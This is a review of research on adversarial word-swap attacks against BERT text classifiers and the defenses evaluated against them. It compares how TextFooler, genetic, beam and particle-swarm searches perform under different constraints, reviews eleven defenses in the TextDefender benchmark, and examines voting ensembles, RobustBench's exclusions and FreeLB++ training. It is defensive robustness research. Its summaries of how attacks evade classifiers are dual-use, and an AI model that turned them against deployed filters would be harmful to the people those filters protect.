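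The attack's success rate fell sharply. The table gives the rates against BERT on the three review datasets and on SNLI and MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The last three rows are for TFAdjusted with one constraint removed in each.

| Attack | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
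| Without the word-similarity limit | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| Without the sentence-similarity limit | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Without the grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |

On IMDB, Yelp and MR, the first two rows probably compare attacks on separately trained BERT models. TextFooler's rates on these datasets are exactly those that follow from Jin and colleagues' published accuracies, so Morris and colleagues probably took them from that earlier paper. On IMDB, for example, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, and 1 − 13.6 / 90.9 = 85.0%. In another experiment, Morris and colleagues ran both attacks on MR themselves and measured 91.1% for TextFooler. With that figure, the drop on MR is 80.5 points instead of 76.0, so the mismatch doesn't weaken the conclusion.

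The word-similarity limit blocks more attacks than the other constraints. Without it, the success rate on IMDB returned to TextFooler's level, even with the stricter sentence check and the grammar checker still in place. Removing the grammar checker never raised the rate by more than two points. However, nobody rated the texts from these partial versions, so the experiment can't show how many of the swaps blocked by the word limit were bad. The workers had judged the word pairs without a surrounding sentence, so the limit may exclude words that would be good synonyms in a particular context.

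Ten randomly chosen MR reviews illustrate what the stricter limits removed. TextFooler flipped nine and TFAdjusted one. Among TextFooler's successes, a story "powerful enough" to thrill became "pompous enough", and a film that was "hardly memorable" became "just memorable". But some of TFAdjusted's successes are plain classifier errors. The classifier labeled one review, which advised readers to "skip the film" and buy the soundtrack, as positive when "film" was changed to "films".

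### Different searches in the same search space

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as more successful than the genetic attack. To test whether its search method was the reason, Morris and colleagues ran both attacks' search methods on 1,000 short film reviews, first with TextFooler's constraints and then with TFAdjusted's.

| Constraints | Search method | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
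|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Greedy (TextFooler) | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77.0 |
| TextFooler | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,225.7 |
| TFAdjusted | Greedy (TextFooler) | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27.1 |
| TFAdjusted | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,431.6 |

The genetic search succeeded more often in both cases, but it used 42 times as many queries under the loose constraints and 164 times as many under the strict ones. Its 3.9-point lead under the loose constraints is larger than sampling error would explain, but its 1.4-point lead under the strict ones could be chance. Changing the constraints had a much larger effect than changing the search, moving the success rate by more than 80 points.

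Morris and colleagues conclude that TextFooler's reported lead came from its looser constraints. The most direct test would have been to run TextFooler's greedy search under the genetic attack's original constraints. They did not do this, but the toolkit's launch results support their conclusion. In those results, each attack ran against BERT on MR under its own constraints, and TextFooler succeeded on 88.7% of reviews, 48 points more than the 40.7% for a faster version of the genetic attack. When both searches used TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search led by about four points.

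This doesn't make the genetic algorithm a particularly good search. Yoo and colleagues compared more methods in three fixed search spaces, which drew replacements from synonym-adjusted word vectors and the dictionaries HowNet and WordNet. The table shows success rates against BERT on 500 MR reviews, with the average number of queries in brackets. Beam search keeps the eight most promising texts at each step instead of one. Particle swarm optimization, like the genetic algorithm, works with a population of altered texts.

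| Search method | Word vectors | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words ranked once (TextFooler) | 17.0% (29) | 53.6% (59) | 54.0% (40) |
| Greedy, words in random order | 17.6% (12) | 48.8% (49) | 53.4% (24) |
| Greedy, all words reconsidered after each swap | 20.6% (35) | 78.6% (214) | 59.4% (69) |
| Beam search | 21.8% (175) | 81.2% (632) | 65.8% (303) |
| Genetic | 21.8% (516) | 80.0% (1,670) | 65.6% (1,063) |
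| Particle swarm | 21.8% (2,413) | 82.4% (2,039) | 65.4% (2,078) |

Here too, the choice of search space usually matters more than the choice of search method. The best method in the word-vector space does far worse than the worst method in either of the other two spaces. On the longer Yelp reviews, the greedy search that reconsiders every word beat the genetic algorithm in all three spaces, using at most a third as many queries. Yoo and colleagues recommend the kind of search TextFooler uses for long texts or when time is short, and beam search or particle swarm otherwise.

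Jin and colleagues' random-order test held the share of changed words fixed. When Yoo and colleagues instead let the random version continue until it succeeded or ran out of words, it did about as well on MR as the ranked version in two of the three spaces. Ranking the words therefore seems to reduce how many an attack has to change more than it improves the chance of success.

### Training on the altered texts

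Morris and colleagues also tested whether better adversarial examples make better training data. They attacked the 9,595 training reviews in MR, which produced 7,382 successful examples with TextFooler and 825 with TFAdjusted. They added each set to the original reviews and trained BERT on the combined data five times, from different random starts. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews, and TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. When they attacked the new models, they found no significant change in robustness from either set.

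This contradicts the gain that Jin and colleagues reported and agrees with the earlier null result for the genetic attack. Morris and colleagues saw large differences in robustness between models trained from different random starts, and even between stages of the same training run. They suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model of each kind and seen an improvement by chance.

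The null result applies to adding a fixed set of examples once. TextAttack can also replace the training texts with altered versions and generate new ones as the model changes. In the toolkit's launch paper, an LSTM trained this way on 3,000 film-review sentences had 29.6% accuracy under TextFooler, up from 2.2%, but its accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 77.3% to 61.9%. The gain is too large to be variation between runs. However, the classifier was small and weak, and the loss on ordinary text would be unacceptable in most uses.

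### What fixed constraints can and cannot show about defenses

Apart from these training experiments, all the attacks ran against undefended classifiers, so the results don't show how a defense would rank under strict constraints. They can separate a better search from a larger search space, and they show that most of TextFooler's reported successes depended on swaps that its inventors' own standard should have excluded. TFAdjusted's low success rate doesn't prove that BERT handles rewording well, because the attack only swaps single words for near neighbors. Morris and colleagues leave open how BERT would handle paraphrases that reliably keep the meaning.

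The same design works for defenses if the tester fixes the whole attack and changes only the training method. Li, Xu and colleagues did this in 2021 with their own constraints. The tester still has to choose how strict to make the constraints, and both extremes cause problems. Under loose constraints, a model counts as robust if it keeps its original answer, even when the meaning of the text has changed. For example, a classifier passes if it still rates the "pompous" story as positive, though a reader might well call the review negative.

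Strict constraints avoid much of this but leave few successful attacks to measure. Suppose a classifier gets 860 of 1,000 short reviews right. At TFAdjusted's success rate of 10.6%, the attack flips about 91 of them. If one defense prevents half of those errors and another prevents 60%, their results differ by about nine texts, while the margin of sampling error for two separate samples is about 17 texts. At TextFooler's rate of 91.1%, the same two defenses would differ by about 78 texts, with a margin of about 40. A benchmark with realistic constraints therefore needs several times as many texts to distinguish the same defenses.

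## Eleven defenses tested under one attack setting

For *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li and colleagues trained BERT with each of eleven defenses and attacked every classifier with TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack under the same limits. They released the code as TextDefender. Adversarial data augmentation and MixADA add altered texts to the training data, while PGD, FreeLB, TA-VAT, InfoBERT and FreeLB++ shift the word vectors during training. The other four defenses are DNE, ASCC, SAFER and RanMASK. The tests leave out interval bound propagation, which works only for particular network structures.

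### Four shared limits

Li and colleagues set the same four limits for all three attacks, in place of the attacks' usual ones, which differ widely. The table shows the four limits applied to a text of average length from each dataset.

| Limit | AG News, 44 words | IMDB, 208 words |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest sentence similarity | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Candidate replacements per word | 50 | 50 |
| Changed words | 30%, about 13 words | 10%, about 21 words |
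| Queries | 50 × 44 = 2,200 | 50 × 208 = 10,400 |

The similarity limit is the one TextFooler uses. Li and colleagues chose the limits on candidates and changed words by looking for the point where loosening them further made little difference to accuracy. They ran five attacks against undefended BERT: the three above, PWWS, and DeepWordBug, which makes typing errors. They tested 10 to 70 candidates per word and found that accuracy under attack hardly fell beyond 50. They chose the caps on changed words in the same way, testing 10% to 50% on AG News and 2% to 14% on IMDB.

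The cap on AG News doesn't seem to have weakened TextFooler. The attack succeeded against undefended BERT on 79.6% of news items, compared with 79.5% in TextAttack's launch test, which had no cap. On IMDB it succeeded on 88.8% of reviews, compared with 100% in the launch test, so the cap may have made some attacks fail there. However, the launch test was small and used a separately trained classifier.

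The limit is 50 queries per word because a greedy attack replaces each word at most once and tries at most 50 candidates for it, so this is nearly always enough. Population-based searches need far more. The genetic search that Morris and colleagues ran made over 3,000 queries per short film review, for which this limit would allow about 1,000. Li and colleagues tried the genetic attack and particle swarm optimization, found that both performed poorly within the limit, and left them out, so the results apply to greedy attackers. Li and colleagues also argue that almost no model could stay accurate against an attacker with a very large number of queries.

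A weakness of this procedure is that all the curves describe an undefended model. A defense that works should force the attacker to change more words or try more candidates. The curve for a defended model might still be falling at 30% changed words, where the curve for undefended BERT has flattened out. In that case, the cap would block attacks that could succeed if it were slightly looser. Plotting the same curves for each defense would show whether this happened.

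The similarity limit of 0.84 is also loose. At that limit, TextFooler's altered texts fell short of the standard for preserved meaning set by Morris and colleagues. The caps on changed words probably exclude some of the worst texts, but a classifier can still lose points in this benchmark for changing its answer when the text's meaning has changed.

### Separate synonym lists

Earlier tests had generally given DNE, ASCC and SAFER the attacker's synonym list, but Li and colleagues did not allow this. Their attackers drew replacements from word vectors adjusted for synonyms, while the defenders used GloVe, a widely used set of ordinary word vectors.

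The two lists still overlapped a lot. The attackers' vocabulary included 69.7% of the words on the defenders' list, and for those words, the attackers' list contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms. If the words had similar numbers of synonyms, the attackers' list covered about half of the defenders' list (0.697 × 0.73 = 0.51). These percentages don't determine the share of the attackers' synonyms that the defense had prepared for, which would matter more to a defender.

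The rule doesn't fit the other methods as well. BERT-Attack has no fixed list to withhold. Augmentation keeps an advantage under the rule because the defender must run some attack to produce the extra training texts. Li and colleagues point out that this requires knowing the attacker's algorithm in advance.

### Results on news items and film reviews

The two tables give clean accuracy and accuracy under each attack, in percent. Differences of less than about four points between two defenses' accuracy under attack could be due to chance.

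**AG News**

| Defense | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 |
| Augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 |
| MixADA | 94.3 | 37.5 | 36.4 | 39.1 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 |
| TA-VAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 |
| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 36.3 | 42.4 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 28.2 | 42.4 |
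| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 37.0 | 32.7 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 |

**IMDB**

| Defense | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Augmentation | 91.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| MixADA | 91.9 | 19.0 | 11.5 | 7.6 |
| PGD | 93.2 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
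| FreeLB | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| TA-VAT | 93.0 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 19.2 |
| InfoBERT | 92.0 | 19.2 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| DNE | 90.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | 87.8 | 19.4 | 14.1 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 91.5 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 92.3 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

Every defense scored higher than undefended BERT under every attack, though a few of the gains are too small to distinguish from chance. FreeLB++, which lets the word vectors shift further than FreeLB does, had the highest accuracy in five of the six attack columns. It also tied for the highest accuracy on unattacked texts in both datasets, while ASCC lost 2.2 points on unattacked texts in AG News and 4.3 in IMDB.

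FreeLB++ led except against BERT-Attack on AG News, where it came seventh with 41.8% and RanMASK came first with 49.5%. Plain FreeLB scored 43.9%, so the larger shifts in FreeLB++ brought no benefit against this attack on AG News, although they added about 20 points against TextFooler.

RanMASK did much worse on IMDB, where it came third under BERT-Attack and seventh under the other two. Its settings may be part of the reason. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, the journal paper on the method, mask 90% of the words on AG News but only 30% on IMDB. If Li and colleagues used the same rates, a masked copy would show, on average, about one of 13 changed words in a news item but about 15 of 21 in a film review.

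SAFER, by contrast, ranked higher on IMDB than on AG News. It was second on IMDB under all three attacks, but on AG News it was fourth under TextBugger, tied for fifth under TextFooler and ninth under BERT-Attack. Its scores changed much less than its rank, ranging from 31.8% to 41.2% on AG News and from 38.5% to 40.0% on IMDB. It ranked higher on IMDB mainly because most other defenses did much worse on the longer texts there.

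Li and colleagues suggest that long texts are harder to defend because they give the attacker more ways to alter them. The limits allow roughly 10³³ altered versions of an average news item and 10⁶⁴ of an average review, before the similarity check. A greedy search tries only a tiny fraction of these, but a longer text also has more words where the classifier might be weak.

The results change if the attacker can choose the strongest of the three attacks against each defense. On AG News, BERT-Attack is the strongest against FreeLB++, leaving 41.8% accuracy, and TextFooler is the strongest against augmentation, leaving 38.6%. FreeLB++ leads augmentation by 12.9 points when both face TextFooler, but by only 3.2 points when each faces its strongest attack, which is within the sampling error. On IMDB, the lowest accuracies are 39.9% for FreeLB++ and 38.5% for SAFER, which are also too close to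 rank. An attacker who tried all three attacks on every text would lower accuracy further, but calculating by how much requires the results for individual texts.

### What the attacker's synonyms are worth

Under TextFooler, more than half of each list-based method's apparent gain on AG News came from using the same list as the attackers. Li and colleagues made the same comparison with TextBugger. Without the shared list, DNE and SAFER lost about as much as they had under TextFooler, and ASCC lost less.

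| Defense | TextFooler, separate lists | TextFooler, shared list | TextBugger, separate lists | TextBugger, shared list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8 | 46.6 | 41.2 | 55.4 |
| DNE | 28.7 | 44.9 | 28.2 | 42.2 |
| ASCC | 28.2 | 39.0 | 37.0 | 44.2 |

If the defenses had used the attacker's synonym list, SAFER, DNE and ASCC would have placed second, third and fourth under TextFooler. With separate lists, SAFER tied for fifth, DNE came ninth and ASCC tenth. Sharing the list would have made synonym-based training look like the main rival to FreeLB++. Li and colleagues recommend that future papers assume the defender doesn't know the attacker's synonyms.

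However, some of the drop may come from the quality of the defender's separate synonym list, not just from the change in what the defender knew. Ordinary word vectors often place opposites close together, so the separate list was probably worse. A classifier that learns to treat "rise" and "fall" alike gains little protection against real synonyms. A fairer test would give the defender a good list from another source, such as the dictionary WordNet.

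The BERT-Attack results also suggest that the mismatch between lists doesn't fully explain DNE's low scores. BERT-Attack doesn't use the attackers' list, yet DNE's gain over undefended BERT on AG News was 15.2 points against BERT-Attack, compared with 9.6 against TextFooler and 4.7 against TextBugger.

### Averaged scores and majority votes

SAFER, RanMASK and DNE all combine the results for altered copies of a text, using 100 copies on AG News and 16 on IMDB. The two common methods are to average the copies' raw scores for each label, or to count each copy's predicted label as one vote and report the share of votes as the confidence.

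The choice between averaging and voting affects what an attacker can see. For example, 100 copies of a news item might have an average score of 0.95 for "sports", and replacing one word might lower it to 0.80. With averaging, the attacker sees the drop, keeps the replacement and looks for another. With voting, the classifier may still label all 100 copies "sports", so the reported confidence stays at 100%. TextFooler would then abandon this word, even though two or three such swaps together might have changed the label.

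Li and colleagues compared the two rules on AG News. These are the accuracies under TextFooler:

| Defense | Averaged scores | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8 | 78.6 |
| RanMASK, 5% of words masked | 21.5 | 68.6 |
| RanMASK, 90% of words masked | 37.9 | 47.9 |

The middle row is the best evidence that voting mostly hides information from the attack. Masking 5% of an average news item means masking about two words. With averaged scores, this left accuracy only 2.4 points above undefended BERT, but with voting, the same classifier appeared far more robust than FreeLB++. Li and colleagues explain that when the random changes are small, nearly all the copies agree, so the reported confidence stays close to 100%. When RanMASK masks 90% of the words, the copies disagree more often, the attacker can see the vote shift, and voting adds only 10 points.

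Li and colleagues conclude that comparing voting defenses with others may be unfair, because researchers had no effective way to attack a vote. They used averaged scores for all three methods in the main tables and recommend that others do the same.

Two of the voting figures, 78.6% and 68.6%, probably come from a different set of runs. Earlier experiments on RanMASK produced the same figures, but undefended BERT kept only 5.6% accuracy in those experiments, and SAFER used TextFooler's synonyms. The table therefore doesn't isolate the effect of voting as well as it appears to. But the earlier experiments also tested averaging scores instead of voting, which gave 26.1% for SAFER and 13.2% for lightly masked RanMASK, so the effect of voting was at least as large when everything else stayed the same.

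Only the TextFooler column of the published table is usable, because the second attack column, headed "TextBugger", mixes results from different attacks. Its figures for undefended BERT (27.2%) and for RanMASK with 90% masking and averaged scores (49.5%) are the BERT-Attack results from the main table, while SAFER's 41.2% is its TextBugger result. The entry for lightly masked RanMASK with averaged scores has exactly the same accuracy and success rate as SAFER's, which looks like a copying error.

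The combining rule can also decide which defense ranks first. Zeng and colleagues tested RanMASK on AG News with RoBERTa as the base model. Under BERT-Attack, it kept 30.0% accuracy with averaged scores, well behind augmentation at 39.1%. With voting, it kept 41.1% and ranked first. They acknowledge that the improvement comes partly from the type of ensemble, but their claim that RanMASK did best under all three of their attacks depends on the voting version. The method's mathematical guarantee also applies to the voting version, so a test with averaged scores evaluates a somewhat different classifier.

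Voting can bring a real improvement too. The distinction between voting and summing scores comes from *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), which combined three image classifiers trained with different defenses. Summing their scores gave 51.9% accuracy under attack, below the best single classifier's 54.9%, because one classifier could be so confident in a wrong answer that it outweighed the other two. Voting gave about 57.4%.

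Devvrit and colleagues designed attacks specifically for voting, which the text studies did not do. One attack repeatedly targets the classifier that is least sure of the correct label among those that still predict it. Under this attack, voting beat the best single classifier by about 2.5 points. That is far less than the 47 points that voting added to SAFER, but the comparison is loose because SAFER's votes are one model's predictions on altered copies of the same text.

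Hiding the scores may still be useful in practice. A company that runs a comment filter can show users only the final decision, which forces attackers to use slower methods that need only the label. But it can do this with any classifier, including undefended BERT. A fair test of voting would hide every defense's scores and attack them all with a label-only method.

### Why RobustBench excludes randomized defenses

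The main benchmark for image classifiers deals with this problem by not admitting such defenses. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, describe a public leaderboard with more than 120 evaluations. They exclude three kinds of classifier:

- Classifiers with zero gradients, whose output doesn't respond to very small changes in the input. An attack that follows the gradient has no direction to go in.
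- Classifiers with a random step. The same image can receive different labels on different runs, so robust accuracy no longer has its usual definition, and the randomness makes standard attacks much less effective.
- Classifiers that solve an optimization problem for every input, because calculating gradients through that process is very difficult or expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that uncertified defenses of these kinds often make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust. They accept that randomness can help and that some proofs of robustness depend on it. They offer to lift the restrictions if someone finds a reliable standard test. Their rules would have excluded SAFER, RanMASK and DNE. The voting versions would also break the rule on gradients, because a vote count doesn't change until some copy changes its label.

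Averaging the scores, as Li and colleagues did, lets the attacker see small changes, but two queries with the same text can still return different scores. A greedy attack may then keep a useless replacement or reject a good one. The random error is 2.5 times as large in an average of 16 copies as in an average of 100, so this problem is worse on IMDB. That could be one reason SAFER did so well there, but RanMASK also used 16 copies and did poorly under two of the three attacks. Randomness can also hurt a defense if an attack stops at a text that the classifier got wrong on one run but would usually get right.

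RobustBench also differs from TextDefender in that it runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the previous ones failed to flip, so an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and colleagues run the evaluations themselves instead of relying on results from a defense's inventors, and they invite other researchers to submit attacks designed for a particular defense. In one case, an attack that used only the model's outputs did much better than those with access to its internals, which suggested that something was obstructing those attacks. When Croce and colleagues restarted the output-only attack 30 times instead of running it once, the model's accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%.

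In TextDefender, Li and colleagues used the same attacks on every defense and didn't adapt any of them to a defense's weak points. This makes the comparison even-handed, but each score is only an upper limit on the accuracy the defense would keep against a determined attacker. The gap between that limit and the true accuracy may be much larger for some defenses than for others.

### One base model and the authors' own method

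All eleven defenses used BERT, and the order may differ on other models. In the RoBERTa tests by Zeng and colleagues, augmentation raised accuracy under TextFooler on AG News by 7.9 points, from 15.8% to 23.7%, compared with a gain of 19.5 points on BERT in TextDefender. RanMASK with averaged scores reached 42.7% in the same RoBERTa test, while on BERT it was level with augmentation. Under BERT-Attack, RanMASK had the highest accuracy in TextDefender but trailed augmentation by nine points on RoBERTa. The two studies may also have used different attack limits and ways of augmenting the data, so the base model is only one possible cause of these differences.

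Li and colleagues developed FreeLB++, so they had an interest in the result, but some of them had also worked on other methods in the comparison. Jiehang Zeng, Jianhan Xu and Xiaoqing Zheng had developed RanMASK, and Linyang Li had co-invented TA-VAT and BERT-Attack, the attack against which FreeLB++ did worst on AG News. Deliberate favoritism is therefore not an obvious explanation for the ranking.

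Unequal tuning is a more plausible concern. Li and colleagues chose the number of training steps for FreeLB++ separately for each dataset, 30 for AG News and 10 for IMDB. For the other methods, they mostly used the original papers' settings, which suited those papers' goals. For FreeLB and similar methods, the goal had mainly been accuracy on unaltered texts. When Li and colleagues made the same change to PGD that turned FreeLB into FreeLB++, PGD also improved sharply. Its low position in the tables therefore reflects its standard settings more than the method itself.

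Li and colleagues found that augmentation produced gains of 16 to 20 points on AG News, depending on the attack. These gains are hard to reconcile with the earlier null result of Morris and colleagues. Chance could account for some of the gain, because Li and colleagues give a single result for each defense, with no range over repeated training runs.

Luck alone is an unlikely explanation, though, because MixADA, a separately trained model that also uses altered texts, gained 12 to 18 points on AG News. On IMDB, both methods gained 8.7 points under TextFooler, but neither gained more than 2 points under BERT-Attack.

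The cap on changed words may explain part of the disagreement. Morris and colleagues attacked their retrained models with TextFooler, which has no cap and can change more words when a model is harder to fool. TextDefender capped the same attack at 30% or 10% of the words. If augmentation mainly raises the number of words that an attacker must change, it would look effective only when the attack is capped. This could be tested by running TextFooler with and without the cap on several augmented models, each trained from a different random start.

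## How the size of the training perturbation changes FreeLB's robustness

FreeLB++ had the best scores in most of TextDefender's tests, and plain FreeLB was well behind it. Both methods train on shifted word vectors in the same way, except that FreeLB++ removes the limit on how far the vectors can move and takes more steps.

### How FreeLB trains a classifier

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, start from the standard objective of adversarial training. Let *X* be the word vectors of a training text, *y* its label, *θ* the model's parameters, *L* the loss and *δ* a shift added to the vectors. Training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss under the worst permitted shift:

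min over *θ* of E [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *r* of *L*(*f*(*X* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ].

E is the average over the training data, and *r* is the maximum length of the shift *δ*. That length, ‖*δ*‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *δ* across the whole text.

Finding the worst shift exactly is impractical, so FreeLB approximates it in *K* steps for each batch of texts:

1. Draw a small random shift. Its typical length is about 0.58*r*.
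2. Run the model on the shifted vectors and calculate the loss. One backward pass through the network then gives two gradients, one for the parameters and one for the shift.
3. Add 1/*K* of the parameter gradient to a running total.
4. Move the shift by a fixed length *α* in the direction that raises the loss fastest: *δ* ← *δ* + *αg* / ‖*g*‖, where *g* is the gradient for the shift.
5. If the shift is now longer than *r*, project it back, which means shrinking it to length *r*.
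6. After *K* rounds of steps 2 to 5, update the parameters once, using the total.

PGD searches for shifts in the same way but trains only on the last one. FreeLB also uses the parameter gradients from the earlier shifts, which take almost no extra computation because the backward passes used in the search also produce them. The effect resembles training on a batch *K* times as large, which is why the method is called FreeLB, short for "free large-batch".

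Zhu, Cheng and colleagues wanted better accuracy on ordinary text and said explicitly that security was not their aim. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, but they found that it raised accuracy on ordinary text. FreeLB raised BERT's score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. They measured robustness only by how much shifting the vectors could raise the loss, and ran no attacks that change words.

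FreeLB looked weak when other researchers did run such attacks. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022) write in *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective* that researchers commonly believed shifting the vectors protected a model less than adding altered texts to the training data. But those researchers had mostly tested settings chosen for ordinary accuracy.

### Raising the cap

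Li and colleagues trained BERT on AG News with three different caps, and once with no cap. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Cap | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 31.5 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 |
| PGD | 1 or none | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 |
| FreeLB | 0.01 | 95.4 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| FreeLB | 0.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| FreeLB | 1 or none | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

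With the smallest cap on perturbation size, PGD was barely more accurate under TextFooler than undefended BERT, which scored 19.1%. Removing the cap more than doubled PGD's accuracy, with nearly all of the gain coming as the cap rose from 0.01 to 0.1. FreeLB gained 15.3 points under TextFooler, mostly as the cap rose from 0.1 to 1. Without a cap, the two methods were too close to rank, so the improvement doesn't depend on FreeLB's particular way of collecting gradients.

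Under BERT-Attack, allowing larger training perturbations improved only PGD. The differences between FreeLB's three scores could be due to chance. Even with the smallest cap on perturbation size, FreeLB was about as accurate under this attack as PGD with no cap.

One of the PGD figures must be wrong. Li and colleagues report an attack success rate of 55.3% alongside the accuracy of 45.2%, which would mean that the classifier labeled 101% of the texts correctly before the attack. If the success rate is correct, the accuracy was about 42.6%, still about twice the accuracy with the smallest cap.

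### Why the number of steps sets the size of the shift

A cap of 1 gave exactly the same results as no cap because the shifts never grew that long. Each step adds a vector of length *α*, so without projection

‖*δ*ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ ‖*δ*ₜ‖ + *α*,

and after *t* steps

‖*δ*ₜ‖ ≤ ‖*δ*₀‖ + *tα*.

The random start *δ*₀ is usually short, and Li and colleagues leave it out, which gives a bound of *tα*. A cap restricts the search only if it is below this bound. For example, 30 steps of length 0.1 can move the vectors by about 3, but a cap of 0.2 would stop them after the first few steps. Without a cap, how far the search can go depends on the number of steps.

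Li and colleagues then varied the number of steps without capping the size of the perturbation. Clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps for both FreeLB and PGD. Accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB and 10 for PGD, then declined. They suggest that too few steps leave most of the surrounding space unexplored, while too many produce vectors that no longer resemble the original text, so training on them harms the model.

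On AG News, FreeLB++ used 30 steps and no cap on the perturbation size. It kept 51.5% accuracy under TextFooler but 41.8% under BERT-Attack, which was lower than plain FreeLB's 43.9%.

Li and colleagues call 0.01 a typical cap on the perturbation's size and cite the FreeLB paper. But in that paper, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues used 0.01 for only one of nine GLUE tasks. For the other eight, they chose caps between 0.15 and 0.6 and took two or three steps of 0.025 to 0.15. On five of those eight tasks, the random start plus the steps taken before the last training pass typically add up to less than the cap, so removing the cap would have changed little, and much less than taking 30 steps instead of two or three.

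The cap of 0.01 also affects how large FreeLB++'s improvement over FreeLB looks. Plain FreeLB scored 31.6% in the main comparison, close to the 30.5% it scored with a cap of 0.01, so Li and colleagues probably used a similarly small cap there. With a cap of 0.1, it scored 36.1%, so FreeLB with its original, larger caps might have scored closer to FreeLB++.

### How a shift of the vectors relates to a word swap

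A word swap also shifts the vectors. Replacing "film" with "movie" adds the difference between the two words' vectors at that position only. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues call their method's adversary "strictly stronger" than one that edits text, because it can produce vectors that don't match any real word.

This is true only if the cap is large enough to include the swaps. If each replacement lies at distance *d* from the original word, changing *m* words produces a shift of *d*√*m*. TextDefender allowed about 13 changes in an average news item, which makes the shift about 3.6*d*. Even a cap of 0.6 would include 13 such changes only if the synonyms lay within about 0.17 of the original words.

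Training on shorter shifts can still help. If *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the word vectors, a small shift *v* changes the loss by about *g* · *v*, so the worst shift of length *r* raises it by about *r*‖*g*‖. Training against that worst shift pushes the model toward smaller gradients, which limits the effect of a small shift in any direction, including toward a synonym.

The argument is weaker for large moves, because the loss may not keep changing at the same rate all the way to another word. Also, a gradient step usually moves every word in the text a little, while an attack replaces a few words and leaves the rest unchanged.

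BERT-Attack chooses words that fit the context, and these may be further from the original words than the near-synonyms that TextFooler uses. This could explain why larger training perturbations didn't help FreeLB against BERT-Attack on AG News. But on IMDB, they raised FreeLB's accuracy under the same attack from 21.7% to 39.9%, so distance can't be the whole explanation.

### Later tests of FreeLB++

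Zhu, Gu and colleagues retested FreeLB++ with 10, 30 and 50 steps under limits close to TextDefender's. They used BERT on IMDB and on SST-2, whose sentences average 17 words. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | SST-2, clean | SST-2, TextFooler | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 92.4 | 32.8 | 91.2 | 30.7 |
| FreeLB | 93.1 | 42.7 | 91.3 | 34.6 |
| FreeLB++, 10 steps | 93.3 | 41.9 | 92.1 | 39.5 |
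| FreeLB++, 30 steps | 93.4 | 45.6 | 92.3 | 49.8 |
| FreeLB++, 50 steps | 92.0 | 45.5 | 92.3 | 50.2 |

On IMDB, FreeLB++ with 30 steps scored 15 points higher than FreeLB, and 20 more steps added almost nothing. On SST-2, FreeLB and the three versions of FreeLB++ scored too close together under TextFooler to rank. One possible reason is that the size of a shift is measured over the whole text, so the same total shift moves each word about 3.4 times as far in a 17-word sentence as in a 200-word review. Plain FreeLB may therefore already shift words far enough in short sentences.

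However, the extra steps did help on SST-2 against particle swarm optimization, one of the slower searches that Li and colleagues had left out. Accuracy under that attack was 23.9% without a defense, 27.8% with FreeLB and 38.4% with FreeLB++ at 50 steps.

Zhu, Gu and colleagues argue that too many steps lower clean accuracy because the shifted vectors move too far past the decision boundary, where the model's prediction changes. Their evidence from FreeLB++ is weak. Between 30 and 50 steps, clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points on SST-2, or about 12 of the 872 sentences, and it didn't fall on IMDB.

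In another experiment, the researchers trained a classifier only on SST-2 sentences that a word-substitution attack had altered, keeping the original labels. It fitted these sentences almost perfectly but classified only about 15% of unaltered test sentences correctly. When they undid the last word substitution in each training sentence, test accuracy rose to about 93%.

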